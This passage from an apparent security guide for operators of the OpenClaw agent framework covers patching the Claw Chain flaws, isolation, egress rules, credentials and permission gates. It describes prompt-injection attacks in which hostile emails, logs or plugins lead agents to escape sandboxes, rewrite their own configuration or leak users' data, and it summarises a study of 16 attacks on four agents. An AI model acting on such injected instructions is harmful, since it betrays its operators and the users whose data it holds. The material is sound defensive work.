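The March fix repaired a separate flaw, which AntAISecurityLab reported, and it came before Cyera had reported Claw Chain. Deployers who mistake it for a Claw Chain fix could remain exposed, because version 2026.3.31 still contains all four Claw Chain flaws.

The March flaw did have the same cause, though. OpenClaw checked a path and then read the file in a separate step, this time in the code that reads from remote sandboxes. The maintainers fixed that code, but the same mistake stayed in the OpenShell code for another three weeks. A patch can fix the reported flaw and leave the same mistake in neighbouring code, so a recently patched component deserves a closer watch for further fixes.

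The timeline also shows how late the usual warnings arrive. The repaired code was public from 23 April. An operator who relied on GitHub's reviewed database would have heard 11 days later, one who followed CVE records 13 days later, and one who waited for Cyera's report 22 days later. Attackers can compare the new version with the old one to work out what the maintainers repaired, and AI makes this much faster. OpenClaw's advisories also link to the exact code change. Operators should therefore subscribe to the project's own releases and treat the databases as a backup.

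### Find every installation

Cyera recommends looking for OpenClaw in the organisation's equipment inventory, or by scanning from outside with a service such as Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. An outside scan finds only gateways reachable from the internet, so it would miss a copy on an employee's laptop that keeps OpenClaw's default local address.

A search by package name can also miss vulnerable copies. It has to include OpenClaw's earlier names and any forks in use, and some vulnerable code sits inside other software. For example, a team may have the client library for AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to web pages and apps, without having chosen to install it. CodeReport Global's *AG-UI Client CVEs* (2026) reports that the library has about 718,000 downloads a week and that 173 packages depend on it. The package manager can list copies nested inside other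 packages, but a finished web page contains its own compiled copy, which stays old until someone rebuilds and republishes the page.

A missed installation tends to show up indirectly, when an unlisted machine connects to a model provider or the provider's bill includes a key that no known agent uses. Connections and bills are both worth checking before anyone declares the inventory complete.

Public counts of exposed installations help little here because they vary so widely. In May 2026, Cyera cited about 65,000 OpenClaw servers reachable from the internet according to the search engine Shodan, and about 180,000 according to ZoomEye, a similar service. Both figures are far below the March count that Li and colleagues cite. These differences probably come more from how each service recognises OpenClaw, and how long it keeps old results, than from any change in the number of servers.

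Neither of Cyera's figures counts the servers running a version older than 2026.4.22, so they don't measure how quickly operators updated. The March checks also predate the Claw Chain fixes.

### Judge whether an attacker can reach the flaw

How an operator should respond to a disclosed flaw usually depends on where the attack starts. Ruflo is a platform for managing AI agents. In *CVSS 10.0*, Antipov (2026) reported that a single web request, sent without a password, opened a command shell inside it. The operator therefore needs to know who can send requests to that server. If a firewall admits only a few trusted machines, most attackers cannot send the request.

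To start Claw Chain, an attacker needs the agent to install a bad plugin or read hostile text, and an email can deliver that text even to an agent behind a firewall. Cyera's advice to put internet-facing servers behind a login or firewall within 24 hours is sensible for other reasons, but it doesn't block this route. An operator with no public server could read that advice and wrongly conclude that the flaws don't affect them.

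An installation that is "not affected" by a disclosed flaw can still be insecure. The two file flaws are in the OpenShell code, so they cannot affect an OpenClaw installation that runs without it. But if that installation uses no sandbox, its commands already have the framework's full access to the host, so an attacker doesn't need a sandbox escape.

An operator who decides to wait because the affected feature is off should write down which setting disables it and check that setting on the running system.

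### Set priorities with scores and exploitation lists

Severity scores give a quick first ranking when several advisories arrive together, but they can vary widely depending on who does the scoring. Under CVSS 3.1, GitHub rated the Claw Chain writing flaw 5.3 (medium), while VulnCheck rated it 9.6 (critical). Cyera used VulnCheck's score in its report.

The two scores differ because GitHub assumed that the attack is difficult and harms only the flawed component. VulnCheck assumed that it is easy and that the harm spreads to other parts of the system and can also stop them working. VulnCheck has the better argument about harm, since the attack's purpose is to write outside the sandbox. GitHub's view of the difficulty looks more realistic, because the attacker has to swap a file in the short interval between two steps. Combining VulnCheck's assumptions about harm with GitHub's about difficulty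 gives a score of 8.2, which is rated high.

VulnCheck also raised its own score for the flaw under the newer CVSS 4.0. The score was 6.0 on 6 May, according to *CVE-2026-44112 Detail* (2026), a page from the US national vulnerability database (NVD), and 8.4 by 13 May. A company that sorted its advisories only on the first day would have filed the flaw under routine maintenance, so it is worth repeating the check a week later.

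Evidence of exploitation, when it exists, is a better guide than a score. CISA, which keeps the government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, also adds brief assessments to CVE records. On 7 May it noted that it knew of no exploitation of the writing flaw and that attackers could not readily automate the attack. Eight days later Cyera, which sells products for this kind of problem, told organisations to treat the flaws as "Priority 1". That urgency was justified for an agent that reads outsiders' text and holds valuable credentials, but an update within the week would have been reasonable for one that handles only its owner's notes.

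A listing can also come too late. In November 2026, CISA flagged a flaw in MONAI Label, an open-source tool for annotating medical images. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026), AI agents had used the flaw to gain a shell with full administrator rights. It was a zero-day, meaning attackers were using it before a fix was available. MONAI Label isn't an agent framework, but the same could happen to one. An operator who waited for the listing would have responded only after attacks had begun, and could not have updated until a fix was released.

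A sensible order is to address reachable flaws that attackers are known to have exploited first, then flaws that a stranger can trigger in this deployment, either by connecting to it or by getting the agent to read something. Deployers can rank the rest by severity score.

### Apply a workaround

A workaround is a temporary measure, but sometimes it is the only one available. CodeReport Global reported five flaws in the AG-UI client, published on 1 November 2026, that all affect versions 0.0.1 to 0.0.58. Three of them had no released fix.

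| AG-UI flaw | Score | Reported status | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirects can disclose information (CVE-2026-120233) | 5.3 | No released fix | Refuse redirects to another site and never forward credentials to one |
| Error responses can use unlimited memory (CVE-2026-120234) | 4.3 | No released fix | Limit the size of responses at a proxy |
| A pause with no expiry time can stall a run (CVE-2026-120237) | 4.3 | No released fix | Cancel any pause that has no deadline |
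| Unfinished event streams can use up resources (CVE-2026-120235) | 4.3 | Fixed in 1.0.0 | Update |
| Weak validation of binary messages (CVE-2026-120236) | 6.3 | Fixed in 1.0.0 | Update |

The evidence for the three open flaws is thin. CodeReport Global relied on the CVE records for two of the five flaws and took the status of all five from a report that the security company Brandefense published on 1 November. At that time, the proposed repairs were public and waiting for the maintainers to accept them, so the maintainers may have released more fixes since. The project's release notes would list any.

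The redirect flaw deserves the most care. If the client still sends its access token when a server redirects it, whoever runs the second server gets the token, and the harm depends on what the token gives access to. CodeReport Global sensibly recommends a list of permitted addresses, but its sample code only checks the address the client is about to contact, so a permitted server could still redirect the client elsewhere. To prevent that, the operator has to turn off automatic redirects or send the traffic through a proxy that refuses them.

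Another advantage of the proxy is that it needs no access to the application's code. A company that bought its web page from someone else usually can't change how the page makes requests, but it may be able to control the network those requests pass through. The pause with no deadline is harder to handle from outside, because a proxy that cuts off long connections would also cut off legitimate runs in which a person takes an hour to answer.

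Two of the Claw Chain flaws are in the sandbox code, but switching the sandbox off would give the agent's commands direct access to the host. Until the update is in place, it would be safer to withdraw the shell and file tools, remove plugins that nobody has reviewed, and stop the agent from reading outsiders' messages. Cyera lists strict egress control among the measures for the first week, but it arguably belongs on the first day, since it doesn't depend on knowing how the attacker got in.

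Some newer tools try to block attacks beneath the application. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026) describes Shirudo, an open-source program that uses AI-written "shields" to mitigate exploits without taking a service offline. The shields use eBPF, which runs small programs inside the core of Linux. In principle, a shield could stop a sandboxed process from writing outside a given folder, because the operating system handles every file operation. A shield would have more difficulty with the false-owner flaw, because the forged request looks like ordinary local traffic and only OpenClaw can identify the owner.

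A workaround can fail without anyone noticing, so the operator should test it by trying the action it is supposed to block. If the proxy forwards a test redirect, or the agent can still run a shell command, the workaround isn't working. A workaround that is too strict is easier to notice because ordinary tasks stop working, but someone may then loosen the rule and reopen the flaw. If no workaround both blocks the attack and leaves the agent useful, turning the agent off for a day or two is often less disruptive than people expect.

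### Install the update

Upgrading to the latest stable release is usually better than upgrading to the lowest version that fixes the advisory in hand. OffSeq's *GHSA-rj6p-xmxr-qj4h* describes another flaw in the local connection that was part of Claw Chain, which could let callers other than the owner skip rules on owner-only tools. It lists the fix as version 2026.4.24 or later, but lists the patch status as unconfirmed. An operator who stopped at 2026.4.22 could therefore still have a problem in the same component.

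Newer versions also change more. AG-UI 1.0.0 introduced a new version of the protocol and changed the order in which the client handles snapshots of an agent's state, so installing it successfully is little evidence that the update works. CodeReport Global recommends updating the related AG-UI packages together, then testing failed connections and malformed messages as well as normal use.

A stolen publishing account is a worse risk than a buggy release, because the thief can put out malicious code under the project's real name. Calling it an urgent security fix would be a good way to get people to install it quickly. Waiting a few days before installing a fix gives others a chance to notice malicious code, but it also gives attackers more time to use the disclosed flaw.

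The Claw Chain dates may illustrate how to weigh these risks. An operator who saw the release on 23 April could have tried it on one unimportant machine for two days and still finished long before GitHub's database listed the flaws. An operator who first heard of the flaws from Cyera on 15 May had much less reason to wait, because the release had been in use for three weeks and a full description of the attack was public. The age of the release therefore matters as much as the date of the warning. A tested workaround is most useful when a release is only hours old and attackers are already exploiting the flaw, because it lets the operator inspect the release before trusting it.

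Operators are safer taking the package name and version from the project's own pages than copying commands from a news article. The workaround should stay in place until they have confirmed that the update works, because if the new version breaks something and they go back to the old one, the flaw returns.

### Confirm the fix

OpenClaw's maintainers set a good example in their advisory for the writing flaw. GitHub's entry records that they confirmed the fix was in the public source for version 2026.4.22, that the downloadable package contained it in compiled form, and that a test for the flaw passed. Each check catches a different mistake. For example, a project can fix its source and still publish a package built from the old code.

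An operator has to extend those checks to the machine where the agent runs. A running process keeps its old code in memory until someone restarts it, and a container keeps using the image it started from, whatever the host's package manager reports. In both cases, the running process reports a different version from the one the operator installed, so the operator needs to check the version in the running process.

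The published range of affected versions for the AG-UI flaws ends at 0.0.58, so a scanner that compares version numbers would probably pass version 1.0.3 as clean. If CodeReport Global is right, three of the flaws are still there, and the operator has to keep a separate record of them because the scanner will no longer flag them.

Testing the behaviour is stronger evidence, but it works better for some flaws than others. The repaired allowlist check now rejects a class of commands that it used to accept, and an operator can confirm this on a test machine with a harmless variable. The file flaws are harder to test because the attack depended on swapping the file at the right moment. The old check would probably also have rejected a link that was already in the folder and pointed outside it, so seeing one rejected now doesn't show that the flaw is fixed. For flaws of this kind, most operators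 have to rely on the version number and the maintainers' own test.

### Look for what an attacker left behind

An update prevents further attacks through the same flaw but does not undo earlier ones. In the Ruflo case, Antipov reported that the shell gave access to keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's services. Those keys work from any computer, so a thief could keep using them after Ruflo's operator installed the fix. The operator also has to cancel the keys with the companies that issued them.

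Cyera likewise tells OpenClaw operators to treat every credential the framework can access as possibly stolen, and to replace them all within 24 hours. This is a lot of work for a flaw with no known exploitation. Replacing everything makes most sense for agents that have read text from outsiders or run unreviewed plugins, and for credentials that would do serious harm if stolen. If there are signs of theft, the operator should cancel the old credentials immediately, even if that stops the agent, and issue new ones only after fixing the flaw.

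Agents also give attackers hiding places that ordinary servers lack. An attacker who has had shell access may be able to add a sentence to the agent's standing instructions, skills or saved conversations, telling the agent, for example, to copy certain messages to an outside address. The framework will still load that sentence after an update. Antivirus software is unlikely to flag it, because it is plain text in a file the agent is supposed to have.

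The search should therefore cover the agent's memory and instruction files, its skills and plugins, its scheduled tasks and its permissions, including the list of approved commands and the devices paired with the gateway. The most reliable method is to compare them with a copy from before an attack was possible. VulnCheck's record lists every version before 2026.4.22 as affected by the writing flaw, so an attack could have happened at any time since the operator first installed OpenClaw with that sandbox. Even a backup from the week before the disclosure may already contain the attacker's changes.

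Logs can help identify an attack, but Cyera argues that each step of the chain looks like normal agent behaviour, since the agent is meant to read files and run commands. An attacker who controlled the host could also have edited the logs stored there. Records kept elsewhere are harder to tamper with, such as the model provider's list of requests for each key or a network proxy's list of the addresses the agent contacted. Use of a key while the agent was off is a strong sign that the key was stolen.

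If the evidence shows that an attacker got a shell, removing suspicious files one at a time is risky, because the operator can't know whether they have found them all. It is safer to save a copy of the machine for investigation and rebuild from a fresh installation of the fixed version, with new containers and new credentials. The operator should restore the agent's memory last, and only after a person has read it. If the agent has months of saved conversations, reading them may be impractical, and it is then better to start with an empty memory.

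## Limiting who can reach the agent and what it can reach

Operators can do much to secure an agent by limiting who can connect to it and what its process can read, change or contact. The operating system, the network or a separate service enforces most of these limits, so they still hold when one of the framework's own checks fails, even if the cause is a flaw that nobody has reported yet.

### Keep the gateway on the local machine

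A server program that listens only on the loopback address, which exists inside a single machine, receives no connections from other computers. The operating system enforces this, so it holds even if the program's login code is faulty. OpenClaw listens this way by default on an ordinary host, which keeps outside computers from reaching flaws in the gateway, the part with the most advisories.

According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, a gateway with no configured address listens on every address when it runs in a container, instead of only on loopback, because forwarding a port into the container would otherwise fail. Other containers on the same network can then connect to it, even if the operator has opened no port to the outside. Setting `gateway.bind` to `loopback` restores the stricter behaviour.

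Opening a port from a container can also bypass the host's firewall. Docker sends traffic for such ports through its own firewall rules, so a blocking rule set in UFW, a common Linux firewall tool, may never apply. OpenClaw recommends putting the rules in a list called DOCKER-USER, which Docker checks first, and then scanning the machine's public address from outside. IPv6 traffic needs its own copy of the rules. A rule that names a network interface can also fail silently on a cloud machine whose interface has a different name.

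Local binding also stops the owner's phone and second laptop from connecting. For personal use, OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* suggests leaving the gateway on loopback and reaching it through an SSH tunnel or Tailscale, a service that joins a person's devices into a private network. Binding to an office network requires a login, a firewall list of known devices and no forwarded port on the router. Chat platforms that OpenClaw polls for messages still work with local binding, but those that deliver messages by calling the operator's server need a way to reach it. Local binding doesn't stop strangers from messaging the agent through a chat platform, since their text doesn't arrive at the gateway's port.

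### Require a login that the gateway does not check alone

OpenClaw's gateway won't start on a non-local address without authentication, and it rejects blank passwords and the placeholder tokens from published examples. But the gateway's own code performs the authentication, so a flaw in that code can defeat it. An SSH login or an authenticating proxy in front of the gateway adds a check by different software, so an attacker has to get past both.

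The gateway grants full operator rights to any caller who uses the shared token, even if the caller requests narrower rights. A team that wants to give a monitoring script read-only access therefore needs a proxy that identifies each caller, or a separate gateway.

A proxy on the same machine as the gateway can make every visitor appear to connect locally, and the gateway automatically approves new devices that connect locally. Current versions refuse connections through such a proxy until the operator lists it in `gateway.trustedProxies`. The proxy must also overwrite the header that reports the visitor's address, because a proxy that only appends to it keeps any false address the visitor put there.

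With authentication, users have to enter a token on each device and wait for a one-time approval, and the operator has to update every client when the token changes. If a password is stored in an environment variable, the gateway keeps accepting it until it restarts, so anyone who replaces a stolen password should check that the old one no longer works.

### Give the agent its own account or machine

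When an agent runs under its own user account, the operating system's kernel checks that account's permissions each time the agent opens a file. The agent can't read the owner's SSH keys or browser profile, whichever tool it uses and however it words the command. This limits the damage from flaws in command policy and tool dispatch, because an attacker who gets past those checks still has only the agent account's permissions.

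Running the agent under a separate account also blocks much of what people install a personal agent for, such as finding a document or using a website where the owner has already logged in. The owner can share one folder with the agent's account, which is safer than moving the agent back into their own account.

A few common setups undo the separation. Some Linux systems let every account read every home directory, and some operators let the agent's account use administrator rights without a password. Docker access is easier to overlook. OpenClaw starts its Docker sandboxes with the ordinary `docker` command, so the gateway's account must be able to control Docker. On a standard installation, anyone who controls Docker can reach the whole host, so sandboxing the agent's commands this way makes a takeover of the gateway more dangerous. Running Docker without root rights largely avoids this,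 as does using Podman, which OpenClaw also supports.

Separate accounts also share the machine's loopback address, so a program under any account can try to connect to the gateway. OpenClaw delays failed logins from the local machine but never locks them out, so a long random token matters even there. A separate computer or rented virtual machine avoids these problems but costs money to run.

### Enclose execution

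OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* describes two arrangements. In the first, the gateway runs on the host and the agent's commands run in a container. This keeps the commands away from the gateway's credentials, but an attacker who takes over the gateway has access to the host. In the second, the whole gateway runs in a container. This protects the host from the gateway, but the agent's commands run in the same container as the gateway's credentials. Putting the gateway and the commands in separate containers on one machine usually means giving the gateway's container control of Docker, which restores much of the host access the container was meant to remove.

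The command sandbox is strict once someone turns it on. According to OpenClaw's *Docker backend*, the container has no network, cannot change its own system files and has none of the kernel's special privileges, so commands that download a page or install a package fail. By default, the container also can't access the agent's ordinary workspace. The sandboxed browser needs a network, so it gets a separate one.

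People who find the sandbox too restrictive tend to loosen it, and some of the exceptions are easy to forget, such as OpenClaw's "elevated" mode, which runs shell commands outside the sandbox. Tightening a setting may also have no immediate effect, because a recently used container can keep its old settings until the operator recreates it.

Containers share the host's kernel, so one serious kernel flaw can be enough to let code escape its container. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends stronger isolation for code that an agent writes, using either gVisor or Kata Containers. gVisor handles a container's requests to the kernel in a separate program, while Kata Containers gives each group of containers a small virtual machine.

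| Isolation | How it works | What an escape requires | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Separate view of files, processes and network on a shared kernel | A kernel flaw or a dangerous setting | Very little |
| Hardened container | The same, with fewer privileges and read-only system files | A kernel flaw that the remaining privileges can reach | Some programs fail |
| Container with gVisor | A separate program handles most kernel requests | A flaw in gVisor, and usually one in the host as well | Slower for programs that make many kernel requests |
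| Virtual machine | Its own kernel on simulated hardware | A flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine | More memory and slower starts |

A hardened container is a reasonable minimum for an agent that handles only its owner's files. If strangers can influence the code it runs, a virtual machine is worth the extra memory it uses. The stronger options are easier to get than they used to be. Docker (2026) offers small virtual machines for running agents, including OpenClaw. Three companies run the large hosted Kubernetes services. Google manages gVisor for its customers and Microsoft manages Kata, but Amazon's customers have to install and patch either one themselves.

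None of these protects a folder that the operator has deliberately shared with the sandbox. The Claw Chain flaws also showed that an attacker may not have to break the isolation technology, because the framework's code for passing files in and out of the sandbox can be flawed.

### The Docker settings that OpenClaw did not check

Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that while OpenClaw passed sandbox settings to Docker unchecked, all of the isolation came from Docker's defaults, which a setting could switch off. Settings could share Docker's control socket with the container or put the container on the host's network, where it could reach services that listen only locally. Two more could turn off seccomp and AppArmor, the Linux features that restrict which requests a process may make to the kernel and which files it may open. A test in the project's code used the control socket as the sample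 value for a folder setting.

The 691-line fix refuses a list of sensitive paths, and also any parent folder that contains one of them.

Operators didn't need to know about the flaw to contain it. Several ordinary rules on the host would have limited the damage earlier:

- **A configuration file that the agent's account cannot write.** This blocks two of the three known ways to insert a bad setting, but not a malicious plugin, which runs inside the gateway's process.
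- **Docker or Podman without root rights.** A container that gains control of the container software then has only the access of an ordinary account. That account's own files remain exposed.
- **A check on each new container by something other than OpenClaw.** On Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, the "restricted" security standard refuses containers that ask for host folders, the host's network or full privileges. Docker accepts add-ons that can do the same on a single machine.
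- **A virtual machine around the gateway and its containers.** An escape then leads to a machine with little on it.

The check on new containers comes closest to replacing the fix, because it rejects the dangerous request no matter who made it. Few people with one agent on a laptop will set one up, so running Docker without root rights is more realistic for them.

OpenClaw's list of forbidden paths has since grown to include folders in the home directory that hold SSH keys and cloud credentials. A list like this protects only what someone has thought to add, and another OpenClaw list had already failed because it was incomplete.

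### The configuration guard that fell behind

OpenClaw gives agents a built-in tool, `gateway`, for managing the framework. This tool used to be able to rewrite the configuration. A guard checked each change against a list of protected settings that the developers maintained by hand, but OpenClaw gained settings faster than they updated the list. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), a manipulated model could therefore change settings for command execution, network proxies, credential forwarding and the operator's policies. The changes survived a restart.

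Only the owner's sessions could use the tool, but that was weak protection because an email the owner asks the agent to summarise can contain an injected instruction. The maintainers rated the flaw high severity because this guard was their explicit boundary between the model and the operator's settings.

Version 2026.4.23 switched to a list of settings the agent could change, mostly for prompts and models, and the guard blocked changes to everything else. This approach protects new settings by default. In the current documentation, the tool can't write configuration at all. An agent requests changes through a separate tool named `openclaw`, and a person must approve them in a restricted session. In a session with Full Access, permitted changes go through without approval.

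One way for an operator running an older version to contain the flaw is to deny the agent the `gateway` tool, which takes one line and closes this route completely. It also stops the agent from reading the configuration, which can contain secrets, but the agent can no longer update or restart the framework when asked. The framework itself enforces the denial, so if the agent's shell commands run on the host under the gateway's account, one of them can still edit the configuration file.

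Making the configuration file read-only also blocks changes made through the shell, because the operating system enforces it. This works only if an account other than the gateway's owns both the file and its folder. Otherwise the gateway's account can restore its own write permission or replace the file. OpenClaw has to write to its usual state folder, so the configuration file needs to be kept somewhere else. OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* names an environment variable, `OPENCLAW_CONFIG_PATH`, that can point to the new location. The operator then has to make configuration changes as an administrator instead of through OpenClaw's web page. The file of approved shell commands is separate and needs its own protection.

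Read-only files block more routes, so they are the better choice for an operator who will take only one of these measures. An agent that reads strangers' text should have both. For such agents, OpenClaw recommends denying `gateway` and the tools that schedule jobs, start other sessions or message them. That list does not include the newer `openclaw` tool, so an operator who wants to prevent the agent from changing the configuration should also deny `openclaw` or keep the agent in restricted sessions.

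NemoClaw, NVIDIA's wrapper for OpenClaw, makes its configuration read-only by building it into the container image. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents by instructing them to change their own configuration files. The instruction worked on OpenClaw and on IronClaw, a security-first rewrite, but failed on NemoClaw and on Nanobot, a deliberately small agent.

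### Deny outbound traffic except to listed addresses

Egress control breaks the gateway chain and also makes it harder to steal data or download more malicious code. The rule has to be set where the agent can't change it, in a firewall, a proxy or the container's network settings.

NemoClaw blocks all outbound connections except those allowed by a policy file, which can specify hosts, ports and types of web request. If the agent tries an unlisted host, the operator can approve or refuse the connection while the agent runs. An operator who gets many requests may start approving them without looking. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices* warns that every permitted address is a possible route for stolen data. As of April 2026, the default list in NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* included GitHub, Telegram and the npm package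 registry, all of which accept uploads from anyone with an account. Operators should remove any that the agent doesn't use.

Rules based on IP addresses go out of date because large services change their addresses often. Podala Narasimha therefore recommends rules based on host names, which need extra software on some systems. The paper's sample policy limits an agent's ordinary connections to the gateway and one model provider, but lets it look up any host name. A stricter policy would also limit lookups, because a program can hide data in the names it looks up and so send it to whoever runs the matching name server.

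A proxy setting alone doesn't stop software from connecting directly. When Docker ran OpenClaw behind a proxy, Node.js, the software OpenClaw runs on, ignored the usual proxy variables, so the setup needed a bridge script of about 20 lines. Connections that ignored the proxy failed in that setup. On a machine that allows direct connections, the same traffic would go straight out, and the operator might believe it was being filtered. Blocking direct connections before adding the proxy avoids this.

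Strict network rules suit agents with a fixed job, but an agent that researches topics on the open web can't work from a short list of allowed hosts. Its operator can instead let it browse widely and keep private data off the machine it runs on.

### Issue narrow, short-lived credentials

An agent can leak any credential it can read. A leaked credential does far less harm if it opens one folder for an hour than if it opens a whole account until someone revokes it.

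The agent may not need to hold the credential. In Docker's arrangement, the proxy outside the virtual machine adds the model provider's API key to each outgoing request. Podala Narasimha applies the same idea to tools, using a separate server that holds the password, carries out the request and returns only the result. This prevents attackers from stealing keys through environment variables and credential files, but a manipulated agent can still send requests through the proxy and run up a bill while it runs. Spending limits at the provider help limit that bill.

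OpenClaw can also run coding work on temporary cloud machines. According to its trust boundary documentation, these machines hold no permanent credentials for GitHub, the cloud or the model provider. Each job gets credentials that last ten minutes, so a thief would have to use them within that time.

If an agent serves several people, its narrow credential should also depend on who is asking. Podala Narasimha proposes exchanging the user's login for a token that identifies both the user and the agent. The service then allows only actions that both are permitted to take. Without this, a junior employee could use an agent with broader access to get records they can't open directly.

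Many services offer only one broad, permanent key per account, which makes all this difficult. Short-lived credentials can also expire halfway through a long task, and the software that renews them becomes another target. A common mistake is to let the agent create new credentials, because anyone who steals its access can then renew it indefinitely. Another is to share the owner's home directory with an otherwise well-isolated sandbox, which exposes every key stored in that directory.

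### What the audit command checks

OpenClaw can check for many of these mistakes itself, and its *Running the security audit* recommends running `openclaw security audit` after any configuration change. The command has more than 100 checks and reports, for example, a gateway open to the network without a login, a token shorter than 24 characters, a dangerous folder shared with a sandbox, or a public chat room connected to an agent that can run shell commands. The last of these comes first in the suggested order of repair, ahead of exposure to the internet.

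With `--fix`, the command repairs only a few things, mainly open group chats and loose file permissions. It won't move the gateway back to loopback or turn on the sandbox.

The ordinary audit reads settings and files but doesn't monitor what the agent does. The published catalogue lists no check of the host's firewall, so the audit could miss a Docker port that bypasses UFW. The catalogue includes a warning for an outdated version of Node.js but none for advisories against OpenClaw itself. The audit also can't determine whether someone has already copied the token, or whether a colleague on the allowlist should have access.

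According to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, the ordinary audit also skips the checks that plugins supply. Adding `--deep` includes them, tries a live connection to the gateway and scans the code of plugins and skills. The scan covers up to 500 source files in each plugin or skill and skips any file larger than one megabyte. Pirch and colleagues found that the scan in the April 2026 version could miss a dangerous function call split across two lines. The maintainers may have improved this since, but a scan that looks for known patterns will always miss some deliberately disguised code.

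Operators can suppress findings they have accepted, and the output then shows that suppressions exist. Checking who added them is worthwhile because an attacker who can edit the configuration could add one too.

### Treating the agent like an untrusted user

The individual controls fit together more easily if deployers assume the model may do anything. Pirch and colleagues take this assumption from operating systems, which have to stay secure whatever their users type. In their May 2026 paper, they compare the model to an untrusted user and tools to the requests that programs make to the kernel, and they say the framework should act as the kernel and check each request. They found that agents often run the model loop, tools, memory and file access inside one application with the same privileges, so nothing beneath the application enforces the rules.

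The tests covered 16 attacks on four agents. Each attack began from a clean copy of a virtual machine, and a kernel monitor helped establish whether the forbidden action had happened. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

| Agent | Design | Successful | Blocked | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Full-featured, with the sandbox off as in the default setup | 16 | 0 | 0 |
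| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a locked container | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Rewrite with security as its main aim | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Small codebase, with the sandbox turned on | 7 | 8 | 1 |

NemoClaw stopped five attacks, all of the kind that a container and an outbound filter should stop. Attackers could not change the framework's code or configuration, read secrets from the environment or the home folder, or fetch arbitrary web pages. They could still read another user's data, tamper with the agent's memory and send messages to strangers.

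OpenClaw's result overstates the risk to a careful operator, because the researchers tested the default settings and a hardened installation would have blocked some of the attacks. Many of the attacks also came from people who already had permission to message the agent, and OpenClaw's maintainers don't promise to protect such users from one another. The result also depended on the model. The main tests used an open-weight Qwen model, but when the researchers repeated the OpenClaw attacks on GPT-5.5 with the same prompts, only 5 of the 16 worked. They argue that better prompts would probably have defeated GPT-5.5 too, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

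Podala Narasimha published the most complete design of this kind in October 2026, for agents that help run Kubernetes systems. The design assumes that the attacker already controls the agent. The paper lists ten threats, from injected instructions to untraceable actions, and requires at least one primary control outside the agent's process for each. It arranges these controls in seven technical layers, plus one for human approval and budgets.

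One of the paper's examples resembles the error-log attack on OpenClaw. An attacker writes a log line containing an instruction for any agent that reads it to shut down a company's checkout service. One agent reads the log and passes a summary to a second agent that plans actions. If the second agent is fooled into requesting the shutdown, a gateway between the agents and their tools blocks the request. If the gateway is misconfigured, Kubernetes still blocks the shutdown under a separate rule that forbids agents from reducing a service to zero copies.

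The second refusal is more valuable because it also applies to an attacker who steals the agent's credential and contacts Kubernetes directly. It takes little work to set up for anyone who already runs Kubernetes. Most of the design is more than one person with an agent on a laptop needs, but separate identities, no default network access and an outside record of actions are useful in a deployment of any size.

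Podala Narasimha evaluated the controls only qualitatively, matching them to threats in a table and talking through four attacks without running them or measuring the effect on speed or the cost. A trial might have caught a small contradiction: the paper's table lets agents restart services automatically on development systems, but its sample gateway policy refuses such restarts. This error only blocks an action the table allows, but with this many policies, another error could let through something harmful.

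The outer layers can have flaws too. For example, a network error in NemoClaw exposed its model server. A wrapper needs updates and an inventory entry like any other software.

### Misuse of access the agent needs

Pirch and colleagues found two attacks that worked on all four agents. A person allowed to talk to the agent could get it to reveal another user's data or to message people outside the conversation. Neither attack required an escape, because each agent already had access to the data and the messaging account and used them when the attacker asked.

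The same problem applies to the agent that reads error logs and reports on Slack. If a log contains a hidden instruction to send the day's errors to another member of the workspace, and the agent follows it, the data goes to the wrong person even though all the controls work correctly. The container runs an ordinary command, the firewall permits a connection to Slack, and the credential is valid and only minutes old.

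By default, OpenClaw now lets an agent with the messaging tool write to other conversations and platforms, which is more access than the job needs. Installations that never set the relevant options get this behaviour when they upgrade. Setting both `allowWithinProvider` and `allowAcrossProviders` to false keeps those messages in the current conversation. The restriction depends on the framework's own code and doesn't cover shell commands, so it is weaker than giving the agent a Slack account that belongs to only one channel.

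A more thorough remedy is to avoid giving one agent all three of private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out. The operator could let one agent read incoming mail and another search company records, with neither able to do both. Someone then has to pass questions and answers between them, which makes the setup much less convenient. Where all three have to be combined, Podala Narasimha recommends requiring a person's approval.

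Some jobs cannot be divided like this. An assistant that answers customers' emails from a company's order records needs all three kinds of access for nearly every reply. If someone manipulates the assistant, isolation can still protect other systems, such as payroll, but the order records remain exposed.

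## Permission gates on what the agent may do

Isolation cannot stop a customer service assistant from sending one customer's address to another. A permission gate can stop some of this misuse because it examines each action separately. For example, it could let the assistant message only the customer who wrote in. How well this works depends on where the gate sits, how it handles actions that match no rule, and whether it interprets each action correctly. Gates that read shell commands often misinterpret them.

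### From a tool call to a decision

When the log-reading agent requests a tool call to post its report, the framework either holds the call and passes it to the gate through a hook, or sends it through a proxy. The gate checks the call against its rules, then allows it, refuses it or asks a person. After a refusal, the model usually receives notice that the call failed and can try something else, so an agent under an attacker's influence may make many attempts.

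In OpenClaw, the operator's code can check a tool call before it runs, using the `before_tool_call` hook. According to OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks*, that code receives the tool's name and arguments and, where OpenClaw can establish them, the requester's platform, ID and roles. It can block the call, rewrite the arguments or request approval. A rule that depends on the sender should refuse the call when the ID is missing, because the requester could be anyone.

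Several plugins can use the hook, and they run in order of priority. A block from any of them is final. If a plugin doesn't block a call, the next one still checks it. The first request for approval freezes the arguments, so later plugins can't change what the person is agreeing to, though they can still block the call. A call that passes the hook is still subject to the sandbox and OpenClaw's own command approvals, so adding a plugin cannot loosen the other controls.

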